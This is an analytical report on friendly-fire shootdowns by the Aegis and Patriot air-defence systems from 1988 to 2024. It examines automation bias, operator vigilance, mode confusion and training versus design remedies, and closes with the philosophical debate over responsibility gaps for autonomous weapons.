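Operators also struggled with the controls. One pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, but it had no effect because the officer coordinating air defence had not finished authorising it. That officer kept pressing "engage" while the computer was prompting him to select a weapon.

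Fogarty found no negligence or culpable conduct by any American and judged that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he used. But he wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the computer's data alone. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, placed the main responsibility on Iran for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. A memorandum that the U.S. Department of Defense released with the report directed the regional commander to withdraw his administrative censure of one person. Rogers received a medal at the end of his tour.

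Crowe accepted that the design needed work. He asked engineers to look into showing on the large screens whether a contact was climbing or descending, and to help captains separate crucial information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

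One objection to the official finding, shared by some other captains in the Gulf, is that Rogers had created much of his own time pressure. Cox notes that Rogers had pursued the gunboats into Iranian waters, a fact the Navy at first removed from the public version of the report. Staying further from the airfield would have helped him, as would a display that showed the airliner climbing.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

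The crew that shot down the British Tornado over Kuwait in March 2003 faced the opposite problem, because their computer misidentified the aircraft as a missile and they accepted its classification. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Patriot's software classified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent towards its base from about 18,000 feet. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

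The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery queried the track by IFF and got no reply. This added very little evidence, though it looked like separate confirmation, because a missing reply was already one of the reasons for the classification.

The Tornado did not reply because its IFF had failed, most likely from a loss of power. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simpler mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider air picture, which would have made them more likely to recognise a returning friendly jet.

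Apparently no one knew that the Tornado's IFF was not working. Ground crew had tested it before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. A British missile unit that routinely checked departing aircraft logged no fault. Yet investigators found no firm evidence that the IFF had responded to any query during the mission. Some power failures did not trigger a warning in the cockpit, and the two airmen could follow the procedure for flying home with a broken IFF only if they knew that theirs was broken.

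The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training focused on generic threats and covered the missiles Iraq had, and how to recognise a false alarm, much less.

The board named eight contributory factors:

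- the broad criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles;
- rules of engagement too weak to stop a crew firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft;
- firing doctrine and crew training;
- the battery's operation without a full network connection;
- the missing Mode 1 codes;
- the failed IFF on the Tornado;
- return routes that took no account of where the Patriots were and how far they could shoot;
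- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

The soldiers at the console could control very few of these factors. The Army, the software's developers and the coalition's planners had settled most of them before the Tornado appeared.

According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a separate US Central Command investigation found that the crew had not been negligent and had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, and nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command's public explanation concentrated on the Tornado's failed IFF. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament the same day that there was no single cause, and listed the classification criteria and the rules of engagement alongside the IFF. The difference matters for design responsibility because the American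 account places the fault in the aircraft, while the British one also places it in the weapon. The British commander who reviewed the case recommended that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure and that aircrews confirm their IFF with a controller after take-off.

On 2 April, eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala in Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports Central Command's summary. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the local air-defence headquarters, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The reports made everyone more confident that it was a missile, and the headquarters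 ordered two missiles fired at it.

The summary did not explain why the operators mistook a jet for a missile, including what their screens showed, whether any equipment had failed and how long they had to decide. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary also mentioned, without details, that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures. Central Command still took no disciplinary action. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

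A network connection might have saved the Tornado, but in this case connected units reinforced one another's mistake. The two batteries were of the same type and were tracking the same jet, so neither provided an independent check on the other. The headquarters might have caught the mistake by looking for a different kind of evidence, such as the flight plans of aircraft returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk.

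### USS Gettysburg, 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. American aircraft had struck Houthi targets in Yemen the previous evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles. As the aircraft returned, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets within about a minute. The two aviators in the first jet watched the missile turn towards them and ejected just before it hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. All four aviators survived.

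Air Force Times, citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the crew mistook them for incoming cruise missiles. The Washington Times (2025) adds that the operators saw unknown contacts on their screens despite "multiple data points" that should have marked them as friendly.

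Much more equipment was faulty when USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 than in the Vincennes case. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on the IFF system, which failed intermittently. Sometimes it displayed out-of-date replies, left out replies in one of its modes or failed to match replies with shared radar tracks. Such faults are hard to notice because an aircraft whose reply the system has lost can look the same as one that never replied. Link 16, the radio network through which American ships and aircraft exchange their positions, had been deteriorating for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its own radar.

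Many sailors knew about the IFF problem, and several watchstanders told investigators that the system often failed. The crew had not reported the faults properly up the chain of command, and the strike group had done little about those it knew of. The watch changed while the jets were returning, and the operators who took over did not know that the IFF was down. They believed that it and Link 16 were working, so they would have taken a missing friendly reply as good evidence of an enemy.

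Very little time passed between the two shots, but people elsewhere in the strike group could have intervened sooner. The group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a missile, and someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the strike group's watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Other calls to stop went unheard or ignored. The cruiser had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

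The crew had much more time to deal with the underlying problems. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strikes. Its commanding officer, Captain Justin Hodges, was surprised to learn that returning strike jets had switched to hunting drones and missiles, and called his superiors to voice concern. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes poor integrated training, a lack of cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up firmly when they think a decision is wrong).

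The investigators found fault at many levels, including over-reliance on the ship's technology, but they blamed the commanding officer most, according to Breaking Defense (2025). They called his decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" and said he could have understood and reduced both the equipment faults and the crew's weaknesses. Hodges left command in January 2025. The War Zone and Air Force Times report that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy withheld the names of those responsible and any penalties, though a senior officer said it had taken action against all the operators involved.

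Investigators had called Rogers prudent in 1988 partly because they applied a different test. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information Rogers had used, while the Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges against the "totality of information available" to him. Rogers would probably have done worse under the second test, since the correct altitude was on a read-out that he and his adviser could have consulted. The newer test gives commanders a strong reason to find out what their equipment is doing, but it is fair only if their ships and subordinates make that information reasonably easy to find.

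The cruiser's captain had not caused the software problem. After the shootdown, the Navy discovered that the IFF fault affected Aegis ships generally, and it has since spent more than $55 million correcting the system's deficiencies. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk of unreliable equipment and an inexperienced strike group. The spending and Wikoff's admission suggest that responsibility was shared more widely than the finding against the captain implies, although the Navy has not said who wrote or approved the faulty code.

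### Comparing the failures

The same outward mistake, firing on a harmless aircraft, had quite different causes in the four cases.

| Case | Malfunction | Miscalculation | Interface | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | None that contributed, according to the investigation | None in the recorded track, which showed a climbing aircraft | No altitude on the large screens; an IFF device that did not follow the selected plane; a changed track number | Unchecked voice reports; an inexperienced air-defence coordinator; a frigate that kept its assessment to itself |
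| Tornado, 2003 | Failed IFF on the aircraft | Software classed a jet as an anti-radiation missile | No cockpit warning of the IFF failure; a missile symbol on the Patriot screen | Training to trust the system; missing codes and communications; poor routing |
| F/A-18, 2003 | None disclosed | Jet taken for a missile, for undisclosed reasons | No details disclosed | Two batteries and a headquarters that reinforced one another's error; breaches of launch procedure |
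| Gettysburg, 2024 | Failing IFF and Link 16 | Hard to separate from the IFF failure and the crew's own judgement | Stale or missing IFF replies that operators could take for an unfriendly aircraft | Faults not passed to the new watch; little joint training; slow orders to stop |

These cases need different remedies. Showing altitude on the large screens might have prevented the Vincennes disaster but would have done little to help the Gettysburg crew, who needed to know that their IFF had failed. Repairing the Tornado's IFF would have saved that aircraft, but the next one with a dead transponder and a similar flight path would still have fallen under the same broad rule. A navy or army has to examine both the equipment and the crew, because looking only for a broken part would miss most of the Vincennes case and looking only at the crew would miss most of the Tornado case.

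### People authorised the firings

A person decided to shoot in each of these cases. Rogers turned the firing key, the crew that shot down the Tornado launched under its self-defence rules, a headquarters ordered the missiles that killed White, and the Gettysburg's captain chose to engage. The incidents are therefore good evidence about how people use automated information, but weaker evidence about what happens when a weapon fires by itself.

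These incidents do not settle whether having a person involved makes such a weapon safer. Aegis had accurate data on the airliner, but people reported it wrongly. Patriot had already misclassified the Tornado, so in automatic mode it would probably have fired too, perhaps sooner. The Patriot crew was the last safeguard against the software's mistake, but they had only a minute to decide, and their training discouraged doubt.

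The sample is also biased because investigators study the engagements that went wrong, so these four shootdowns can show how supervision fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does. Crews who correctly hold their fire are rarely the subject of a public report. The officer who suggested that the target might be a commercial aircraft, the sailors on Sides and whoever left the third Super Hornet alone appear in the record only because someone else nearby made a fatal or nearly fatal decision.

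Machine learning was not a deciding factor in any of these investigations either. If the system had used a learned classifier, the British board would have had no written criteria to fault, but its findings about isolation, training and the failed IFF would still have applied.

Early reports can also be wrong about whether an automated weapon fired at all. After three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", and surface-to-air missiles were suspected. A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited sources who said a piloted Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. Central Command opened an investigation, but when CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* mentioned the shootdowns again in December, it cited no findings from it.

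## Why do operators lose awareness of what an automated weapon is doing?

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper on industrial plants by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, gives the classic explanation of why people lose track of the machines they supervise. Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they consider people slow and unreliable, but leave an operator to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator also gets little practice at running the plant by hand, yet has to do so when something goes wrong and the work takes more skill than usual.

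Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could monitor a machine well for long. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour before their attention slips. If designers chose a computer because it decides faster than a person, the person cannot check its decisions in real time. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

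Patriot crews fit this description closely. They spend far more time monitoring than fighting, and the crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute to assess the aircraft. But operators can lose awareness in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

### Falling vigilance and complacency

After the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003, Major General Michael Vane asked the US Army's researchers how crews could be alert at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the Army's work on the problem, thinks it is unrealistic to expect sustained vigilance from anyone in that job. Watching for rare events is stressful mental work, and automation often adds to it because more complex systems have more status indicators to monitor.

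A complacent operator has stopped checking the machine because it has always been right, whereas an operator whose vigilance is falling is still trying to pay attention but failing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla. While testing the company's driver-assistance system in 2016, he became so comfortable that he drove past his exits, absorbed in emails and calls, even though he knew he was not supposed to do this.

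The more reliable an automated system is, the more complacent its supervisor becomes, and the less likely they are to notice critical information and intervene effectively. A literature review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, calls this the "automation conundrum". Unreliable machines cause the opposite problem, because when most alarms are false, operators stop responding even to the real ones.

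Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested how fatigue affects military personnel doing a version of their own job, which is to search sonar images for threats on the ocean floor. They kept 41 active-duty personnel awake for more than 24 hours and analysed the results of 36. The participants searched once without help while alert, then, as they grew more tired, three times with software that highlighted likely targets. Their detection accuracy held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because the Navy uses operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate a suspected threat. The participants also came to trust the software less, though its behaviour had not changed. Nobody searched without the software while tired,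 so the experiment can't show how much it helped.

### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and in an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction or label, as the crew that fired on the Tornado did. Neither requires time pressure. Kahn and colleagues cite the British Post Office, whose faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. A software error was far more likely than fraud by hundreds of them.

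In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, for automation bias. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at each partly or fully obscured plane. In most rounds they then received advice, which they were told came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

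Participants switched their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the predicted rate was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge corrects this. The experimental changes had smaller effects. Harder rounds raised the switching rate by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7.

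The curve is suggestive, but the researchers could not assign people a background in AI, so something else about those people might explain it. Only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both knowledge questions completely right, so a high score mostly reflected familiarity and experience. Changing an answer is also not necessarily a sign of bias, since the advice was sometimes right. More usefully, among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

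*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports more dramatic results from two studies, the first in a laboratory and the second online. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, so its advice was worthless. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, and nobody told them whether they had been right.

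| | Laboratory study (135 people) | Online study (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers that were correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

Participants in the online study ended up less accurate than random guessing. If someone is right 65 percent of the time, a robot that contradicts them at random will be wrong in 65 percent of those cases, so following it is worse than guessing. The robot's human appearance made little difference, as people still reversed 65.1 percent of their answers when a plain machine responded in a text box.

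The participants had some reason to defer to the robot if they were unsure of their own answers and assumed that a machine built for the task was fairly good at it. They were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers on average, and those who gave in had been less confident than those who held firm. The robot had warned them that it could be wrong, but they had no way to discover that it was guessing. The experiments therefore show how readily people trust an untested machine when their own evidence is weak. They are less informative about an operator with strong evidence, such as a correct altitude on a read-out.

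People may defer to a human adviser just as readily. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in a command-and-control simulation. The cadets then faced a dilemma about sacrificing soldiers or civilians. When the assistant advised minimising total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. Of those 30 cadets, 28 changed it again when the assistant recommended the opposite. Because the dilemma had no correct answer, the study cannot show whether the cadets trusted the robot too much. It does show that months of working with the robot had not made them resistant to its advice.

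Adding a person may even make decisions worse if that person cannot tell when to overrule the machine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. The review found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Combining them reduced accuracy when the AI was better than the person at the task and improved it when the AI was not.

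### Not knowing what mode the system is in

An alert and properly sceptical operator can still give the wrong order by misunderstanding how the machine will respond. The 2003 shootdown of the American F/A-18 may have happened this way. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

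According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired by itself. The interceptor switched on its seeker, found no ballistic missile and homed in on the Navy jet. The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

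Hawley's account differs from US Central Command's public summary, in which the headquarters ordered the missiles fired. If Hawley is right, nobody chose to shoot, and the weapon fired on its own because of an order that its operators understood differently. The precaution made things worse by giving the word "ready" a second meaning. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board had judged the evidence with hindsight.

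Mode confusion is more likely when designers change a system without properly telling the people who use it. Boeing added software to its 737 Max that could push the nose down, and did not explain the change well to pilots. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Kahn and colleagues recount that American accident investigators found the pilots had not responded to the software as Boeing had assumed they would when it assessed the danger.

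### Lost skills and sudden handovers

Operators who rarely do a task by hand get worse at it. They may also adopt the machine's errors. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people classified images with help from a biased AI. They kept making its errors after the researchers took it away, and the bias spread to ambiguous images.

Taking back control is also difficult because operators usually have to do it when the situation is already bad. In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings aboard Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot shut off. The pilots then stalled the plane, something its automation normally prevented. They had to work out what was happening while flying the aircraft, and a flood of alarms made this very hard. A Patriot crew faces a similar task in its "one minute of panic".

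*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 204 students did simulated air traffic control. Half used software that moved aircraft off collision courses by itself. The other half used software that only highlighted aircraft at the same height on converging paths, and the students had to decide whether the planes would come too close. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the highlighting software resolved the missed conflicts faster than the other group, probably because they had been assessing the traffic all along.

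All the students caught fewer of the conflicts the software missed when they felt more overloaded or tired than usual. They caught more when they trusted the software more than usual, which is surprising if trust leads to complacency. In an earlier experiment, the same team found that rising trust slowed people's responses. The two results do not strictly contradict each other, because the first concerns accuracy and the second speed, but they suggest that telling operators to trust a system less is not a reliable remedy.

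### Does more automation make failures worse?

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the best-known attempt to answer this question, their meta-analysis of 18 experiments (Onnasch et al., 2014). Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation ("DOA"). The degree rises as the machine does more of a given step or takes on later steps in the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

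The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated the correlation between the degree of automation and each outcome. A correlation of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 means that it always went with a lower one.

| Outcome | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
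| Operators' own ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped when the system worked normally but hurt when it failed. The researchers compare this to felling a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and the ranking method shows the direction of an effect better than its size.

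The trade-off looked sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six studies that spanned this change, the correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, though only a few of them measured such performance. A Patriot crew makes much the same change when it switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and found no such trade-off. They concluded that the idea has little to offer designers of complex systems. Wickens and colleagues replied that the simulated failure was a plant valve that would not close, while the software helping the operators kept working. Good software that keeps working could well help people deal with a broken valve. They added that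 the study had only eight crews in each group and no measure of routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did point to the trade-off.

This reply is persuasive about the one experiment but does not answer the larger objection. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results from simple tasks can predict performance in complex work at all, because complex systems behave in ways that cannot be predicted from their parts. Most of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Wickens and colleagues accept that few studies used real operators and call the question open.

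### Patriot and Aegis crews

Hawley had warned the Army about the dangers of automated air defence in a 1992 paper. An officer who investigated the 2003 Patriot shootdowns told him that the paper had predicted everything. The Army was very pleased with Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War, and it then staffed the system with less experienced crews and gave them less training. The training was mostly rote drills, which Hawley thought made the operators as brittle as the software.

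Hawley claims that an automated system in the hands of a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. A crew that approves whatever the computer recommends will fire at the same targets as the computer would alone. American rules required "positive human control" of such weapons without clearly defining it, and Hawley found that developers and commanders considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the console.

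The claim is convincing as a description of results, but it leaves out one way a poor crew can be worse than no crew. Operators can add their own errors as well as fail to catch the machine's. The crew of USS Vincennes, for example, fired on an airliner that their computer was correctly tracking as it climbed.

Kahn and colleagues, comparing Patriot with the Navy's Aegis for CSET, put more of the blame on organisations. They point out that the two systems offer much the same choices, from manual identification of tracks to automatic firing that a person can halt, but that the services used them very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, even when Aegis could do it automatically, and warned them in a 1991 training manual that the IFF equipment might be faulty.

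If similar machines produce different habits, the habits cannot come from the machine alone. But the comparison is not controlled, because Patriot often faces ballistic missiles, which leave less time for discussion, and a ship has more people to spare. The Navy's approach also did not guarantee scepticism. Under the same 1991 manual, sailors who were short of time and had no IFF reply were to assume that the contact was an enemy. In December 2024, a month after CSET published its study, the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American jet, and investigators listed over-reliance on the ship's technology among the causes.

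After 2003, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's labels. Hawley still judged in 2017 that training was too short and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews continued to make similar mistakes whenever events departed from the script.

### What experiments on civilians can show

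Griffiths and colleagues randomly assigned their students to one of two versions of the software, so they can reasonably attribute the difference in speed to the software. Accident reports cannot establish causes in this way, because no one can randomly assign the conditions of a real shootdown.

However, the work of Holbrook and colleagues does not show that a military crew would give in to a wrong machine 60 percent of the time. They acknowledge that their task does not resemble real targeting and was not particularly stressful, and they call for tests on people with relevant expertise. Unlike the participants, a trained crew also has colleagues who may object, knowledge of the day's flights and experience of how the machine fails.

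Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from civilians. The Patriot cases are a reason to expect a difference, since the Army had trained its crews to trust the machine. Civilians may therefore show less automation bias than soldiers, or more if the soldiers' training has taught them to question the machine. An experiment on untrained people can't settle which effect is larger.

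The military studies from 2025 only partly fill the gap, and neither tested a crew facing an incoming missile. Smith and colleagues tested trained personnel who were tired but in no danger, and Tossell and colleagues tested cadets with an average age of 19.

Machine learning can also make a weapon's mistakes harder to anticipate. Experienced Patriot operators can learn which kinds of track the software tends to get wrong, because its rules stay the same until someone rewrites them. Retraining a learned classifier may change its mistakes without changing anything on the display, so the crew might not realize that their experience is out of date.

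### Is training or design the better remedy?

Operators often misunderstand their machines, which supports the case for training. Kahn and colleagues recommend standards that users must meet before they operate a system. In the aircraft survey, participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. This suggests that skill protects people from bad advice, although skilled people also had fewer mistakes to correct. Hawley wants crews to practise on hard and unusual cases until they know when to trust the system, including when to let it run without intervening, because a crew that distrusts Patriot during a mass missile attack may be overwhelmed.

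Those who favour design can reply that airline pilots are among the most thoroughly trained operators, yet they have still failed to cope with confusing automation. The experimental evidence for their view is also stronger. The students in Griffiths and colleagues' study recovered faster when the software left the decision to them. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports a similar result for a simulated weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified the target but left them in control of releasing the weapon than when the whole process was automatic.

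Not every design change works, though. In December 2023 Tesla sent two million cars an update with more prominent warnings to keep drivers attentive, and four months later the American road safety regulator began investigating whether the update was adequate. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see a machine's advice, but participants in their own study had to answer first, with no time limit, and most still abandoned their answer when the robot disagreed.

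The evidence so far gives stronger support to design where there is time for a person to decide. Giving operators a real part in each decision seems to keep them more aware than asking them to watch. But this is hardest to do with the most automated weapons. Against ballistic missiles, the crew has to use its judgement to decide when to enter and leave automatic mode, which depends largely on training and doctrine.

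The Pentagon usually settles a weapon's requirements at the start and leaves most serious evaluation until development is nearly complete, when little money or time remains to change the design. A commander who receives a badly designed system can retrain the crew but cannot redesign the console. Hawley wants experienced operators to try prototypes much earlier, because specialists in his field can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make with a system but are much better at preventing them once they have a working version to test.

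## Are commanders and operators responsible for what a failed weapon does?

Crews often can't tell that an automated weapon is wrong, and they have little time to find out. That gives them a good excuse, and their commander may have one too if nobody explained how the weapon could fail. Some philosophers think that once weapons learn and choose for themselves, everyone involved will have a good excuse, so nobody will be responsible for the people the weapons kill.

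### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the argument about learning machines in general. He starts from the usual view that responsibility requires knowledge and control. With ordinary machines, this requirement clearly divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. The manual explains what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it takes over control from the manufacturer. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no user expects that from a candle.

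Learning machines upset this arrangement because their behaviour depends partly on what they have encountered since leaving the factory. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to a building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building told the lift to do it. The lift isn't defective either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors to improve. A supervisor can't always help, because people often use such machines for tasks where the machine is faster or better informed than they are. Matthias thinks society will not give these machines up, so it will have to address the responsibility gap both legally and morally.

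In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) applies the idea to weapons. He imagines an aircraft, controlled by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms to surrender. It does so for a reason, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, but Sparrow finds nobody to put on trial when the machine does it.

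If the programmers warned the buyers that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyers accepted the risk. If the weapon learns from experience, blaming its programmers would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. A commander who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the deaths they cause. But Sparrow argues that if a weapon really chooses its own targets, at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. A machine that could suffer in the relevant way would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

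The argument has five premises:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if there is typically nobody who is responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. People are responsible only for what they can control and foresee.
3. Programmers and commanders cannot control or foresee the choices of a sufficiently autonomous weapon.
4. The weapon itself cannot be responsible.
5. There is nobody else who could be.

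Sparrow defends the first premise mainly by appealing to respect. He argues that an army that kills people owes them and their families someone who will answer for the decision. He accepts that nobody may be responsible for individual accidents in war, and objects only to weapons that would make this normal.

He stipulates that the machine in his example understood the situation and made no error, so it neither malfunctioned nor miscalculated. He also thought that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to artillery. His argument therefore doesn't excuse anyone involved with Patriot, whose software follows rules that people wrote. Matthias's version applies more easily to a weapon with a learned classifier, since it requires only that people cannot predict the machine's behaviour. But if engineers stop the classifier from learning before anyone uses it, testers can at least measure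 how often it errs. Matthias dismisses such statistics in a footnote because they can't guarantee that the machine will get a particular case right. That test of foresight is too strict, because a driver who speeds past a school is to blame for the risk even if he can't predict which child will step into the road, or whether any will.

### How critics reply

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) rejects the premise that commanders lack control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if there is an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen without that order. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The commander controls whether anyone in the region risks being bombed, because without the order there would be no drone. This control does not extend to whether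 the drone bombs one particular column, because in slightly different circumstances it would have bombed another, or none.

Himmelreich compares this to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Himmelreich adds a second example because a killer has bad intentions and a commander may not. The leader of a mountain rescue team sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save an injured climber, and the climber and one ranger die. The leader has to explain the decision to take that risk, and perhaps apologise, even if it was the right decision. Whether the leader also deserves blame depends on what they knew and how carefully they decided.

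This is convincing when the commander had a real choice about using the weapon, a condition Himmelreich sets. It applies better to the officers who sent Patriot batteries to Al Udeid than to the lieutenant who had about two minutes to use one. It also falls short of what Sparrow asked for. The families of the surrendering soldiers would learn who decided to run the risk, but not who decided to kill the soldiers, because no person made that decision. A commander with a real choice can't avoid responsibility by not deploying the weapon, either. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that it may be wrong to refuse an AI system that could reasonably be expected to spare civilians.

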